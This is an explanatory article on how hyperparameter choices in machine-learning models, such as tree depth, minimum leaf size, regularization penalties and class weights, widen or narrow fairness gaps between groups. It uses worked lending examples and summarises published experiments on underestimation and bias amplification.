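# How Hyperparameter Choices Affect Algorithmic Fairness

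## Hyperparameters, group fairness metrics and bias in training data

A hyperparameter is a setting that a developer fixes before training a machine-learning model, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether models treat people differently by sex, race, age or similar characteristics. Two models trained on the same data with different hyperparameters can be about equally accurate, yet one can show a much wider gap between men and women. Such gaps matter because this kind of software is now used in hiring, credit assessment and criminal justice (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness Testing*). The question became prominent when Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022) searched thousands of combinations of settings for five common algorithms in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*.

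### Settings and learned parameters

Training estimates a model's parameters from past records. In logistic regression, which adds up evidence for and against an outcome, the parameters are the weights on each piece of evidence. In a decision tree, they are the questions at each fork. Hyperparameters control how training runs, and they cannot be determined from the training records alone. If training also set a tree's depth, for example, the tree would grow until it had memorised every record, including the noise. A configuration is a set of values for all of a model's hyperparameters.

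Many of the studies concern decision trees and random forests. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions about their features ("is this person under 30?") until each person reaches a leaf, where the tree predicts the most common outcome among the training records in that leaf. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the records and averages their predictions. Maximum depth limits how many questions in a row can lead to a leaf. Minimum leaf size sets the fewest training records a leaf may hold. Feature sampling (`max_features`) sets how many randomly drawn features the algorithm considers when choosing each question. The number of trees can also be set. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the manual page for *RandomForestClassifier* gives the defaults as 100 trees, unlimited depth, a minimum of one record per leaf, and the square root of the number of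 features for each question (four out of sixteen, for example).

Other settings apply more widely. Penalty strength determines how much training penalises large weights, which keeps the model simple. The loss function determines how training scores a wrong prediction. Class weights determine how much each record counts, depending on its outcome. In scikit-learn's "balanced" mode, with 250 approvals and 750 refusals, each approval counts as 2 records and each refusal as about 0.67. These weights do not depend on the person's group. The learning rate determines how much each training step adjusts a neural network's weights.

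Regularization is any setting that keeps a model simpler so that it does not fit noise. Examples include a strong penalty, a shallow tree and a large minimum leaf size. A model with too little regularization overfits, meaning it does well on its training records but worse on new ones, while too much makes it underfit and miss real patterns.

### How tuning works

Tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one that scores best on data held out from training. Scoring on the training records would favour a model that repeats the answers it has seen. Developers therefore usually split their records into a training set, a validation set for comparing configurations, and a test set used once, at the end, to evaluate the chosen configuration. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains, repeatedly adjusting settings until the test score looks good leaks knowledge of the test set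 into the model. Fairness scores have the same problem, because a configuration picked for its small gap on one set of people may owe part of that result to luck.

A grid search tries every combination of the listed values, so three depths, four leaf sizes and two feature settings make 24 configurations. A random search draws a fixed number of configurations from given ranges, which takes less computation when there are many settings. When records are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead of a single validation set. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used for scoring, and average the scores. With five parts, the grid of 24 configurations requires 120 rounds of training.

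According to scikit-learn's *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator*, a search scores classifiers by accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, unless the developer specifies another metric. A search with this default therefore selects hyperparameters without measuring the gap between groups.

### Measuring the gap between groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that researchers use to divide people into groups for comparison. Chen and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions, from group fairness, which compares rates across groups. The metrics below all measure group fairness and are calculated from a confusion table, which counts each combination of predicted and actual outcomes. Suppose a lender's model assesses 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The positive,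 or favourable, prediction is approval.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 80 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 20 | 16 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 20 | 6 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 80 | 54 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable prediction. The true positive rate is the share approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among those who would default. The remaining metrics compare these rates.

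| Metric | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | A: 100/200; B: 30/100 | 50%; 30% |
| True positive rate | A: 80/100; B: 24/40 | 80%; 60% |
| False positive rate | A: 20/100; B: 6/60 | 20%; 10% |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | 80 − 60 | 20 points |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | (20 + 10)/2 | 15 points |
| Predictive equality ratio | 10/20 | 0.50 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 30/50 | 0.60 |

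EOD is the absolute gap in true positive rates, so here it measures how much more often the model turns down good borrowers from group B. AOD is the mean of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, instead defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the two gaps, which would be 20 points here. Predictive equality means equal false positive rates, and studies often report it as the lowest group rate divided by the highest. It matters most where a positive prediction does harm, as when a bank's model flags a customer for fraud.

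The disparate impact ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, and people often judge it against an 80% threshold. The threshold comes from US employment rules, under which agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The lender's model has a ratio of 0.60, well below the threshold. But according to Fairlearn's guide, the rule has no validity outside that legal setting, and even there a ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination.

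These metrics can give conflicting results for the same model. In group A, 50% of applicants would repay, compared with 40% in group B, so a model that made no mistakes would approve those shares. Its EOD and AOD would be zero, but its disparate impact ratio would be 0.80, right on the threshold. A useless model can also get perfect fairness scores. A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction, would show no gap between the groups if it approved all 300 applicants, but its accuracy would be 47%, compared with 79% for the model in the table. Researchers therefore usually look at fairness and accuracy together. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations where neither can be improved without worsening the other.

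### Four datasets

The same few public datasets recur throughout this literature. The sizes and favourable outcomes here follow Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Favourable outcome | Groups compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Census | 48,842 | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | High income | Sex, race |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Does not reoffend | Sex, race |
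| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether an applicant is a good credit risk | Good credit | Sex |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether a customer will subscribe to a bank's offer | Subscribes | Age |

The choice of favourable outcome affects some fairness metrics. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) also uses the COMPAS records but counts reoffending as the positive outcome. Swapping the labels turns the gap in false positive rates into the gap in true positive rates. In the lending example, the swap would lower EOD from 20 points to 10 without changing any decision. AOD would stay at 15 because it averages both gaps. Comparing EOD figures from two studies therefore requires checking which outcome each one labels favourable.

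### Negative legacy, under-representation and underestimation

A gap between groups in a model's predictions can come from the data or from training. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) called unfair sampling or labelling in the training data "negative legacy". In their example, a bank that has refused minority applicants without assessing them has too few of those people in its records. If the bank has also rejected applicants it should have approved, some labels are wrong, and a model that matches every label will reproduce the unfairness, which limits what hyperparameter tuning can do.

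Under-representation is a shortage of records. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a dataset's failure to adequately reflect parts of the population. Unfair sampling is one cause, so the term overlaps with negative legacy, but a group can also have few records with a particular outcome in data that was collected fairly. By Cunningham and Delany's count, women make up 33% of the records in Adult Census, and women with high incomes make up only 4%. Whatever the reason for this shortage, a model has relatively few examples of high-income women to learn from.

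Underestimation happens in training. The model predicts the favourable outcome for a group less often than that outcome occurs in the data. Kamishima and colleagues trace it to the finite size of the training set: an algorithm that would make fair decisions given unlimited records may make unfair ones given a limited number. Cunningham and Delany connect it to underfitting, where a model picks up the strong, common patterns and misses the rare ones. Their underestimation score for a group is

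underestimation score = (share of the group that the model predicts favourable) ÷ (share of the group that is favourable in the data)

A score below 1 means the model underestimates the group. In the lending example, the score is 50/50 = 1 for group A and 30/40 = 0.75 for group B.

The score does not measure whether the predictions are correct. A model that approved 40 applicants from group B, all of whom would later default, would score a perfect 1 with a true positive rate of zero. A score of 1 also does not mean that the groups are approved at equal rates. If the model approved 50% of group A and 40% of group B, both scores would be 1, and its decisions would reproduce the ten-point difference in the data. Cunningham and Delany likewise point out that a model with no underestimation can still be biased against the minority group.

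### Two meanings of "amplify"

Researchers often write that a model or a hyperparameter "amplifies" bias, and they use the word for two different comparisons.

Amplification against the data means the gap in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in the records. In the lending example, the groups' repayment rates differ by 10 points and their approval rates by 20, so the model amplifies the gap. Kamishima and colleagues recount a real case from Adult Census, where the share of men who have high incomes exceeds the share of women who do by 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, widened that difference to about 0.34 in its predictions. Removing sex from the training data reduced it only to 0.28, because other features carry information about sex.

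*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general measure of the same thing. For every pairing of a group with an outcome, it subtracts the rate in the data from the rate in the predictions. It counts the difference as positive if it increases the skew already in the data, then averages over all the pairings. For the lender, group A contributes nothing. Group B's approvals fall from 40% to 30% and its refusals rise from 60% to 70%, so two of the four pairings contribute 0.10 each and the average is 0.05. A value of zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the data, so they are still very biased if the data are badly skewed.

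Amplification against the default means that one configuration produces a larger gap than another, usually the one the library supplies. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues measure the spread of EOD and AOD among configurations about as accurate as the default, or better, although they ask whether hyperparameters can "amplify or suppress discrimination present in the input dataset", which sounds like a comparison with the data.

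A configuration can amplify bias relative to the default without amplifying the bias in the data. Suppose the lender's default configuration approved 48% of group A and 44% of group B, and a different configuration approved 48% and 40%. The gap doubles from 4 points to 8 but remains smaller than the 10-point gap in the data. Researchers need selection rates to compare a model with its data, because EOD and AOD measure errors against the recorded outcomes. Treated as predictions, those outcomes would by definition have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group.

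Subramonian and colleagues use a different baseline. They divide the difference in test error between two groups when both share one model by the difference when each group has its own model. They count a ratio above 1 as amplification, so in their work the word means that the error gap is larger when the groups share a model.

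## Why a setting that ignores groups can change the gap between them

A maximum depth or a penalty applies to every training record in the same way, whatever the person's group. It can still change the gap between groups, because groups differ in which features separate their qualified members from the rest and in how many records show the difference. If a setting keeps a model from using a feature, accuracy falls most for the group whose predictions depend most on it.

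Two examples show how this works. Each uses invented records for 1,000 loan applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The features do not include group membership. A decision tree approves everyone in a leaf if more than half of the leaf's training records are labeled "qualified".

### A shallow tree that misses a scarce signal

In the degree example, most qualified applicants from group A have high incomes, while most qualified applicants from group B have low incomes and a degree.

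| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Qualified, both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 500 (450 qualified) | 0 | 90% |
| Low income, degree | 50 (40 qualified) | 50 (45 qualified) | 85% |
| Low income, no degree | 250 (20 qualified) | 150 (15 qualified) | 9% |

Suppose that half of the high earners also have a degree and that it makes no difference to their chances. The most useful single split is then on income. A tree with a maximum depth of 1 makes only that split, so it has two leaves. It approves the high earners. Of the 500 low earners, only 120 (24%) are qualified, so it refuses them all, including everyone in group B.

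With a maximum depth of 2, the tree can also split the low earners by degree. The new leaf for low-income graduates holds 100 people, 85 of them qualified, and the tree approves all 100.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate, A | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| True positive rate, B | 0% | 75% |
| EOD | 88.2 points | 21.1 points |
| Selection rates, A and B | 62.5%; 0% | 68.8%; 25% |
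| Underestimation score, B | 0 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 90% |

The degree question helps both groups, but it helps group B more because low-income graduates make up 45 of its 60 qualified applicants (75%), compared with 40 of the 510 in group A (8%). Some of the gap remains at depth 2 because the tree cannot identify the 15 qualified applicants in group B who have neither a high income nor a degree. The tree also still amplifies the gap in the data. Qualification rates differ by 34 points (64% in group A and 30% in group B), while selection rates differ by 44 points.

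A minimum leaf size can cause the same failure even with no limit on depth. The leaf for low-income graduates holds 100 records, so any minimum above 100 rules out the degree split, and the tree again predicts refusal for all of group B. Because the minimum is a count of records, its effect depends on the size of the dataset. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, the leaf would hold 1,000 records, and a minimum of 101 would still allow the split.

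Cunningham and Delany connect this underfitting to underestimation, and they warn that excessive regularization can cause it. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) list four contributors to underestimation: regularization, noise in the outcome, a rare favourable outcome and a small group. They treat the last two as distinct problems. On synthetic admissions data, they found that underestimation grew as regularization became stronger. Noise is the part of the outcome that depends on factors missing from the data. When noise is high, only fairly simple models do well on new records, so ordinary tuning leads developers towards models that underfit.

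### A deeper tree that learns biased labels

In the postcode example, some of the records are wrong. Half of each group has a high income, and 80% of those high earners are qualified. But because of past decisions, only 30 of group B's 100 high earners are labelled "qualified", when 80 should be. All low earners are unqualified and correctly labelled.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
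| High income | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, truly qualified | 320 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled qualified | 320 | 30 |
| Low income, none qualified | 400 | 100 |

At depth 1, the tree again splits on income. Of the 500 high earners, 350 (70%) are labelled "qualified", so the tree approves them all and selects half of each group. At depth 2, it can split the high earners by postcode. If the two groups live in different postcodes, one leaf holds group A's high earners, 80% of whom are labelled qualified, and the other holds group B's, of whom only 30% are, so the tree rejects all of group B's high earners.

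| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates, A and B | 50%; 50% | 50%; 0% |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 85% | 89% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 90% | 84% |

Here the extra depth creates the gap in selection rates. A minimum leaf size above 100 also has the opposite effect from before. It keeps the rates equal by ruling out the postcode split, because group B's leaf holds exactly 100 people.

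Ordinary tuning would choose depth 2 in both examples, since accuracy on recorded labels rises from 83% to 90% in one and from 85% to 89% in the other. In the postcode example, checking accuracy on a validation set doesn't reveal the problem, because its labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Fairness metrics that depend on those labels can also be misleading. On the recorded labels, the depth-1 tree has a false positive rate of 17% for group A and 41% for group B, which looks like undue leniency towards group B, but both rates are 17% when measured against the true labels.

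Whether more depth narrows or widens a gap depends on the kind of bias in the data. A more flexible model can narrow the gap by using accurate but scarce evidence in a group's favour, but if the labels are unfair to that group, it can widen the gap by learning the unfairness more precisely.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that, on US income data, trees of depth 1 or 2 were less unfair than deeper ones, the same direction as in the postcode example. Unequal treatment grew with complexity until it levelled off. The measure of unequal treatment was how well a second model could recover a person's group from Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. This measure does not compare error rates, so a deeper tree could score worse on it and still approve more qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group, as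 the deeper tree does in the degree example.

### Feature sampling

A random forest uses only a random subset of the features at each split, so a useful feature is sometimes left out. With 16 features and the default of four per split, each feature has a one in four chance of being available.

To see what this does in the degree example, take a forest in which every tree starts with income and stops at depth 2, and suppose that the features other than income and degree carry no information. For a low-income graduate, the trees that draw the degree feature give a score of 0.85. The others split on something irrelevant and give about 0.24. The forest averages them:

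- with four features per fork, 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.39, and the forest refuses
- with twelve features per fork, 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.70, and the forest approves

The same change hurts group B in the postcode example. Its high earners score 0.30 in trees that draw the postcode and 0.70 in trees that do not, so raising the number of features per fork from four to twelve lowers their average score from 0.60 to 0.40. Drawing more features per fork therefore closes one gap and opens the other, as extra depth did. The effect should be weaker in deeper trees, because a feature not drawn at one fork can be drawn at a later one.

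Feature sampling also affects how extreme a forest's scores are. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, explain that when more features are available at each fork, the trees are more likely to split on the same ones. This makes the trees more alike, so averaging them pulls the scores less towards the middle. In a simulation with ten features, scores ranged from 0.012 to 0.984 when all ten were available at each fork, and from 0.030 to 0.952 when two were. The average score was almost the same in both cases.

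Such a small difference can grow when a developer corrects the scores afterwards. With a rare outcome, developers often keep every positive record and only a sample of the negatives, which makes positives look more common than they are. A standard formula then converts each score *s* back, given the share *β* of negatives that the developer kept:

corrected score = *βs* ÷ (*βs* − *s* + 1)

With *β* = 0.03, the top score of 0.984 becomes 0.649, while 0.952 becomes 0.373. If a lender approved everyone above 0.5 after this correction, the forest with two features per fork would approve nobody. Because the formula is so steep near the top, the forest with ten features per fork also gave an average corrected score 4.9% higher. On real wildfire records from Alberta, the predicted number of fires varied by more than 40% across choices of feature sampling and *β*. Phelps and colleagues did not compare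 groups of people, but selection rates would be vulnerable to the same problem, especially for a group with many members near the cut-off.

### Penalties and training time

A penalty on large weights does most to suppress features that matter to few people. Ridge regression, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the squared prediction errors, has a simple formula for this. Suppose that a feature applies to *n* people, that their average outcome differs from the baseline by *d*, and that the model has already fixed the baseline. Training then chooses

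weight = *d* × *n* ÷ (*n* + *λ*)

where *λ* is the penalty strength. Every additional person with the feature adds to the benefit of a large weight, while the cost of that weight stays the same.

In the degree example, low earners have a baseline of 0.24. Without a penalty, the 100 low earners with a degree score 0.61 higher, at 0.85. With *λ* = 200, the model keeps only a third of that difference and scores them 0.44, below the cut-off. If 1,000 low earners had degrees, the model would keep 83% of the difference and score them at about 0.75.

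In the postcode example, the penalty helps group B. High earners have a baseline of 0.70, and group B's postcode subtracts 0.40 for 100 people. High earners there score 0.30 without a penalty, but with *λ* = 200 they score 0.57 and get their loans.

Subramonian and colleagues analysed ridge regression under much more general conditions. In their model, each group has its own distribution of features, true relationship between features and outcome, and amount of label noise. They derived a formula for each group's expected test error as the sum of bias and variance. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from patterns the model systematically misses, and variance is error from the particular records it happened to train on. A stronger penalty generally raises bias and lowers variance, and the balance can differ between groups.

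Their results suggest that there may be a best penalty strength for avoiding amplification, which they define as a shared model widening the error gap between groups. A developer who keeps increasing or reducing the penalty could pass that best value. They found something similar for training time. Training usually starts with small weights and gradually enlarges them, so stopping early limits their size much as a penalty does. They also found error gaps that did not close as the model gained parameters, and amplification even between groups of equal size. However, they used a linear model as a stand-in for a neural network, and they note that some of the mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks.

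In the theoretical note *How to Make Machine Learning Financial Recommendations More Fair*, Nguyen, Tizpaz-Niari and Kreinovich (2023) try to explain an earlier empirical finding that many hyperparameters affected fairness, but only the number of features used for training and the number of training iterations improved it consistently. The note concerns financial decisions that experienced specialists make largely by intuition, so there are no precise rules to program.

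Both settings could plausibly change the gap between groups, because the number of features determines which distinctions a model can make and the number of iterations determines how far it can develop them. But the degree and postcode examples show that increasing either one need not help in every dataset. If a bank trains a model on its specialists' prejudiced past decisions, extra features and iterations could make the model reproduce that prejudice more faithfully. A consistent improvement across several datasets may therefore reflect a kind of bias those datasets share.

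### Loss functions, class weights and the cut-off

Depth, leaf size, feature sampling and penalties all change the score that a person receives. Loss functions and class weights can also change the score at which the model says yes. Suppose that an applicant has probability *p* of being qualified. Approving that person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. Approval is the cheaper choice when

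*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

When false positives and false negatives count equally, the cut-off is 0.5. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives an example with a cut-off of 0.25, which corresponds to counting a false negative three times as much as a false positive. Weighting positive records fourfold makes false negatives count four times as much and lowers the cut-off to 0.2.

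*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that if scores are calibrated within each group, the cut-off that minimises the loss is the same for every group and depends only on the loss function. Calibrated means, for example, that 30% of the people in a group who score 0.3 turn out to be qualified. A shared cut-off can still produce very different selection rates, because one group may have many more members just above or below it. When a developer moves the cut-off, the selection rate changes more for the group with more people in the range it crosses.

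The depth-1 tree in the degree example does not meet the calibration condition. It gives all low earners a score of 0.24, but 20% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B are qualified. The score is slightly too high for group A and too low for group B, so a cut-off that suits one group may not suit the other.

The effect of fourfold weights depends on both the example and the depth. In the table, the gap is EOD for the degree example and the difference in selection rates for the postcode example. Accuracy in the postcode example is measured against the truth.

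| | Depth 1, equal weights | Depth 1, fourfold | Depth 2, equal weights | Depth 2, fourfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree: gap | 88.2 points | 0 | 21.1 points | 21.1 points |
| Degree: accuracy | 83% | 57% | 90% | 90% |
| Postcode: gap | 0 | 0 | 50 points | 0 |
| Postcode: accuracy | 90% | 90% | 84% | 90% |

At depth 1 in the degree example, the low earners' score of 0.24 is above the new cut-off of 0.2, so the tree approves all 1,000 applicants. This closes the gap, but accuracy falls to 57%. At depth 2 the weights change nothing because low-income graduates were already approved and the other low earners score 0.09, well below the cut-off. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the useless depth-1 tree over the depth-2 tree.

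In the postcode example, the fourfold weights undo the damage at depth 2. Group B's high earners score 0.30 because of the false labels, so they pass a cut-off of 0.2, while the low earners score zero and do not. But accuracy on the recorded labels falls from 89% to 85%, so a search that maximizes accuracy would reject this configuration.

Scikit-learn's "balanced" mode would not help in either example. It sets the cut-off to the share of positives in the training data, which is 0.57 in the degree example and 0.35 in the postcode example. Neither value changes a decision at either depth. In the degree example, the mode even makes approval harder because positives are the more common outcome.

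### Trees grown to purity and rare outcomes

Besides learning real patterns or false labels, a tree with no limits on its flexibility can fit noise, and this too can change how often it predicts the favourable outcome. Developers commonly grow the trees in a random forest to purity, which means adding questions until every leaf contains records with only one outcome.

Many researchers believe that models trained on a rare outcome predict it too seldom. Blanzeisky and Cunningham, for example, say that if the rare outcome makes up 30% of the training data, a model is likely to predict it less than 30% of the time. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) dispute this view for decision trees in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*. The "minority class" in their title means the rarer outcome, not a minority group of people.

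They argue, in part, that researchers have mistaken the effect of the cut-off for a fault in the model. They describe a simulation in which the outcome occurs in about 0.22% of cases and none of a million cases has a probability above 0.06. With a cut-off of 0.5, even a model that assigned every case its exact probability would never predict the outcome. For the same reason, a low score for someone who turns out to be positive is not evidence that the score was too low.

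The degree example shows both problems. At depth 1, the tree approves none of the 60 qualified applicants in group B. It gives each of the group's 200 applicants a score of 0.24, which implies 0.24 × 200 = 48 qualified applicants, 12 too few. The rest of the shortfall comes from the cut-off, which rejects everyone with that score. A lender that used the scores directly, for instance to set interest rates, would underrate group B far less than the approvals suggest.

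The other part of the argument is a proof that trees grown to purity can overpredict the rare outcome. The simplest case has *n* records, only one of them positive, and features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Arrange the records in a line by the value of one feature. The tree places each boundary halfway between neighbouring records, so a positive record in the middle of the line gets half of the gap on either side. If the positive record is at the end of the line, its region runs all the way to the edge and is half as large again on average. The algorithm needs only one question to isolate a record at the end, so it selects such a feature whenever there is one. With *m* features to choose from, and all splits on the chosen feature, the expected share of new cases that the tree predicts as positive is

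(3 − ((*n* − 2)/*n*)^*m*) ÷ (2(*n* + 1))

With ten records and two features, this share is 10.7%, while the true share is 10%. Phelps and colleagues then simulated ordinary trees, which can combine the two features, and the share rose to 11.8%. In further simulations with 5 to 2,000 positives and features that were still only noise, trees grown to purity predicted 11% to 30% too many positives.

The overprediction can occur even when the features predict the outcome. In 2024 simulations with such features, Phelps and colleagues found almost no overprediction when outcomes were balanced, but about 23% when positives made up 2% of the records. A forest doesn't remove the overprediction, because averaging many trees cancels their random errors but not an error they share.

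Limiting a tree's depth can remove this overprediction. In one simulation, 17% of cases were positive and only two of the ten features mattered. Across 10,000 runs with 500 training records each, trees grown to purity overpredicted positives by 10%, while trees with a maximum depth of 2 were within 1% of the correct total. A depth of 2 was the ideal limit in this simulation because it was exactly what the tree needed to represent the true pattern. In the degree example, a limit of 1 is too strict and causes underestimation.

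These findings are consistent if the claims about underestimation apply to models too simple for the data and the proof applies to trees complex enough to fit noise. The direction of the error can still vary. When one feature fully determined the outcome, Phelps and colleagues found errors in both directions, depending on where the true boundary lay. For fairness, overpredicting a rare favourable outcome is at best a mixed benefit, because a tree that has fitted noise may give the extra approvals to the wrong people.

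### Simplicity as a source of inequity

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues more generally that simple models harm disadvantaged groups. It considers a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits a fixed share. Each applicant's true merit depends on their features and not on their group, but the features that lead to high merit are less common in the disadvantaged group. Specifically, for any two combinations of features, the one with higher merit has a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants.

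The authors define a simple model as one that sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit, as shallow decision trees do. They also mention the usual rule that stops a tree from splitting when too few records would remain, so setting a minimum leaf size is also a way to simplify a model. They judge each model by efficiency, the average merit of the people it admits, and by equity, the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group.

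They prove that every simple model is improvable, meaning that some more complex model does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. To prove this, they look for a cell that contains disadvantaged applicants with above-average merit, or advantaged applicants with below-average merit, and move those applicants into a cell of their own.

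They also prove that simplification creates an incentive to discriminate. Group membership adds nothing to the ranking when the model has full information, but once the model has merged people of different merit into one cell, group membership helps predict the features it dropped. Dividing the cells by group then raises efficiency and lowers equity.

Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 applicants from each group compete for 100 places, and that merit consists entirely of writing a strong essay. Sixty applicants in the advantaged group and 30 in the disadvantaged group have written one.

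| How the college admits | Admitted with strong essays | Admitted from the disadvantaged group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 45% | 50% |
| Advantaged group first | 60% | 0% |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then at random | 55% | 59% |
| All strong essays first, then at random | 90% | 36% |

Without essays, a college that cares only about merit gains by favouring the advantaged group. Picking out the strong essays from disadvantaged applicants improves both measures over random admission, consistent with the theorem. Reading everyone's essays is the most accurate method, but it admits fewer disadvantaged applicants than random admission does. The theorem guarantees only that some more complex model is better.

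When a developer tunes a model by raising the maximum depth, the algorithm selects new splits by how well they fit the labels, regardless of whether they help the disadvantaged group. A new split might identify strong applicants in that group, as the degree question does, or it might act as a stand-in for group membership, as the postcode question does.

The theorem also assumes that each cell's value is the true average merit of its members, so it does not cover the postcode example, where the labels are false and the simpler tree is fairer and more accurate against the truth. The degree example also departs from the assumptions, because group B has the larger share of graduates among low earners, so dividing that cell by group would favour group B.

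Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased after such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see individual records. If that is right, withholding a feature harmed applicants without a criminal record in the group the policy was partly meant to help, because they could no longer show employers that they had no record.

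## Experiments that change one setting at a time

To isolate the effect of one hyperparameter, a researcher trains the same algorithm on the same records several times, changing only that setting, and compares the groups' results. Most such experiments on tabular data (rows and columns) vary how complex the model can be. In most of these, simpler models were less fair to the group with fewer favourable records. A few studies found the opposite, but they measured fairness differently or changed more than one thing.

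### Fewer trees and smaller trees

Cunningham and Delany trained gradient boosting on Adult Census, first with 5 trees and then with 50. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Accuracy was 85% with 5 trees and 86% with 50, so accuracy alone would give a developer little reason to prefer either. But 11% of the women in the data earn over $50,000, and the 5-tree model predicted a high income for only 6%, an underestimation score of about 0.55. The 50-tree model also predicted too few high incomes, especially for women, though its shortfall was smaller.

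The 0.5 cut-off may explain some of this. Boosting starts everyone at the same score, here 0.24 because 24% of all people have high incomes, and five small corrections may not lift many scores above 0.5. A woman whose score rose from 0.24 to 0.45 would still count as a low earner. If the cut-off is part of the cause, lowering it would recover some of the difference without adding trees.

The second comparison used seven features from the COMPAS records, and each model was a single decision tree. One tree was limited to 30 leaves, and the other had 1,349. The small tree was more accurate on new records, because the features predict reoffending only weakly and the large tree had fitted noise. The small tree also underestimated reoffending more, particularly among white defendants. Tuning for accuracy on COMPAS would therefore select the tree that underestimated more, whereas on Adult the more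 accurate model underestimated less.

Reoffending is the positive outcome in COMPAS, so the simpler tree was too lenient towards white defendants, whereas the simpler model on Adult was too pessimistic about women. Each comparison involves only two models, and Cunningham and Delany call their results preliminary, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

### Penalty strength and an artificial group

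In the same paper, Cunningham and Delany controlled how scarce a group was by adding an artificial feature to two small datasets, one about students' knowledge of a subject (403 records) and one about wholesale customers (440 records). The feature put each record in a majority or a minority. In one version, the minority made up 30% of the records with each outcome. In the other, it made up 30% of the records with the unfavourable outcome but only 15% of those with the favourable one.

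They then trained a neural network with increasingly strong penalties on its weights. In both versions of the data, strong penalties made the network underestimate how many records were favourable. The make-up of the data determined whether this affected one group more. Where the minority was equally common among both outcomes, the network underestimated it about as much as everyone else. Where the minority was scarce among the favourable records, the network underestimated it more.

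However, favourable records were extremely scarce. Cunningham and Delany trained on a third of the student records. Their proportions imply that this third held about 35 favourable records, about five of them from the minority. The corresponding minority figure for the wholesale data is about eleven. Moving two or three records between the training and test sets could noticeably change the result.

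Cunningham and Delany also ran seven classifiers on these datasets with scikit-learn's default settings, adding training iterations only where a model had not finished learning. The decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting did not underestimate the minority. The other four did: logistic regression, naive Bayes, the neural network and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training records. The default decision tree and random forest have no depth limit, so their results fit Phelps and colleagues' finding that trees grown to purity tend to predict too many positives. Cunningham and Delany warn against concluding that trees are immune, since a developer can restrict a tree's size, and it may then underestimate the minority as the 30-leaf tree did. They add that tuning could improve the other four classifiers considerably.

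### Synthetic admissions data

Blanzeisky and Cunningham tested the same idea with more records and more algorithms. They simulated 5,000 university applicants, half of them in a disadvantaged group. Each applicant has an IQ score between 80 and 120 and a score on the SAT, a US admissions test. The SAT score depends partly on IQ and partly on group, and the disadvantaged group scores lower on average. Admission depends on the SAT score and some randomness, so the disadvantaged group has a lower admission rate. They trained models on 70% of the applicants, tested on the rest, repeated each experiment 20 times and reported the median underestimation score.

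Four of their seven classifiers have an explicit setting for regularization: decision trees, gradient boosting, neural networks and logistic regression. In all four, stronger regularization was linked to worse underestimation. Some of these algorithms regularize by limiting trees and others by shrinking weights, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one implementation.

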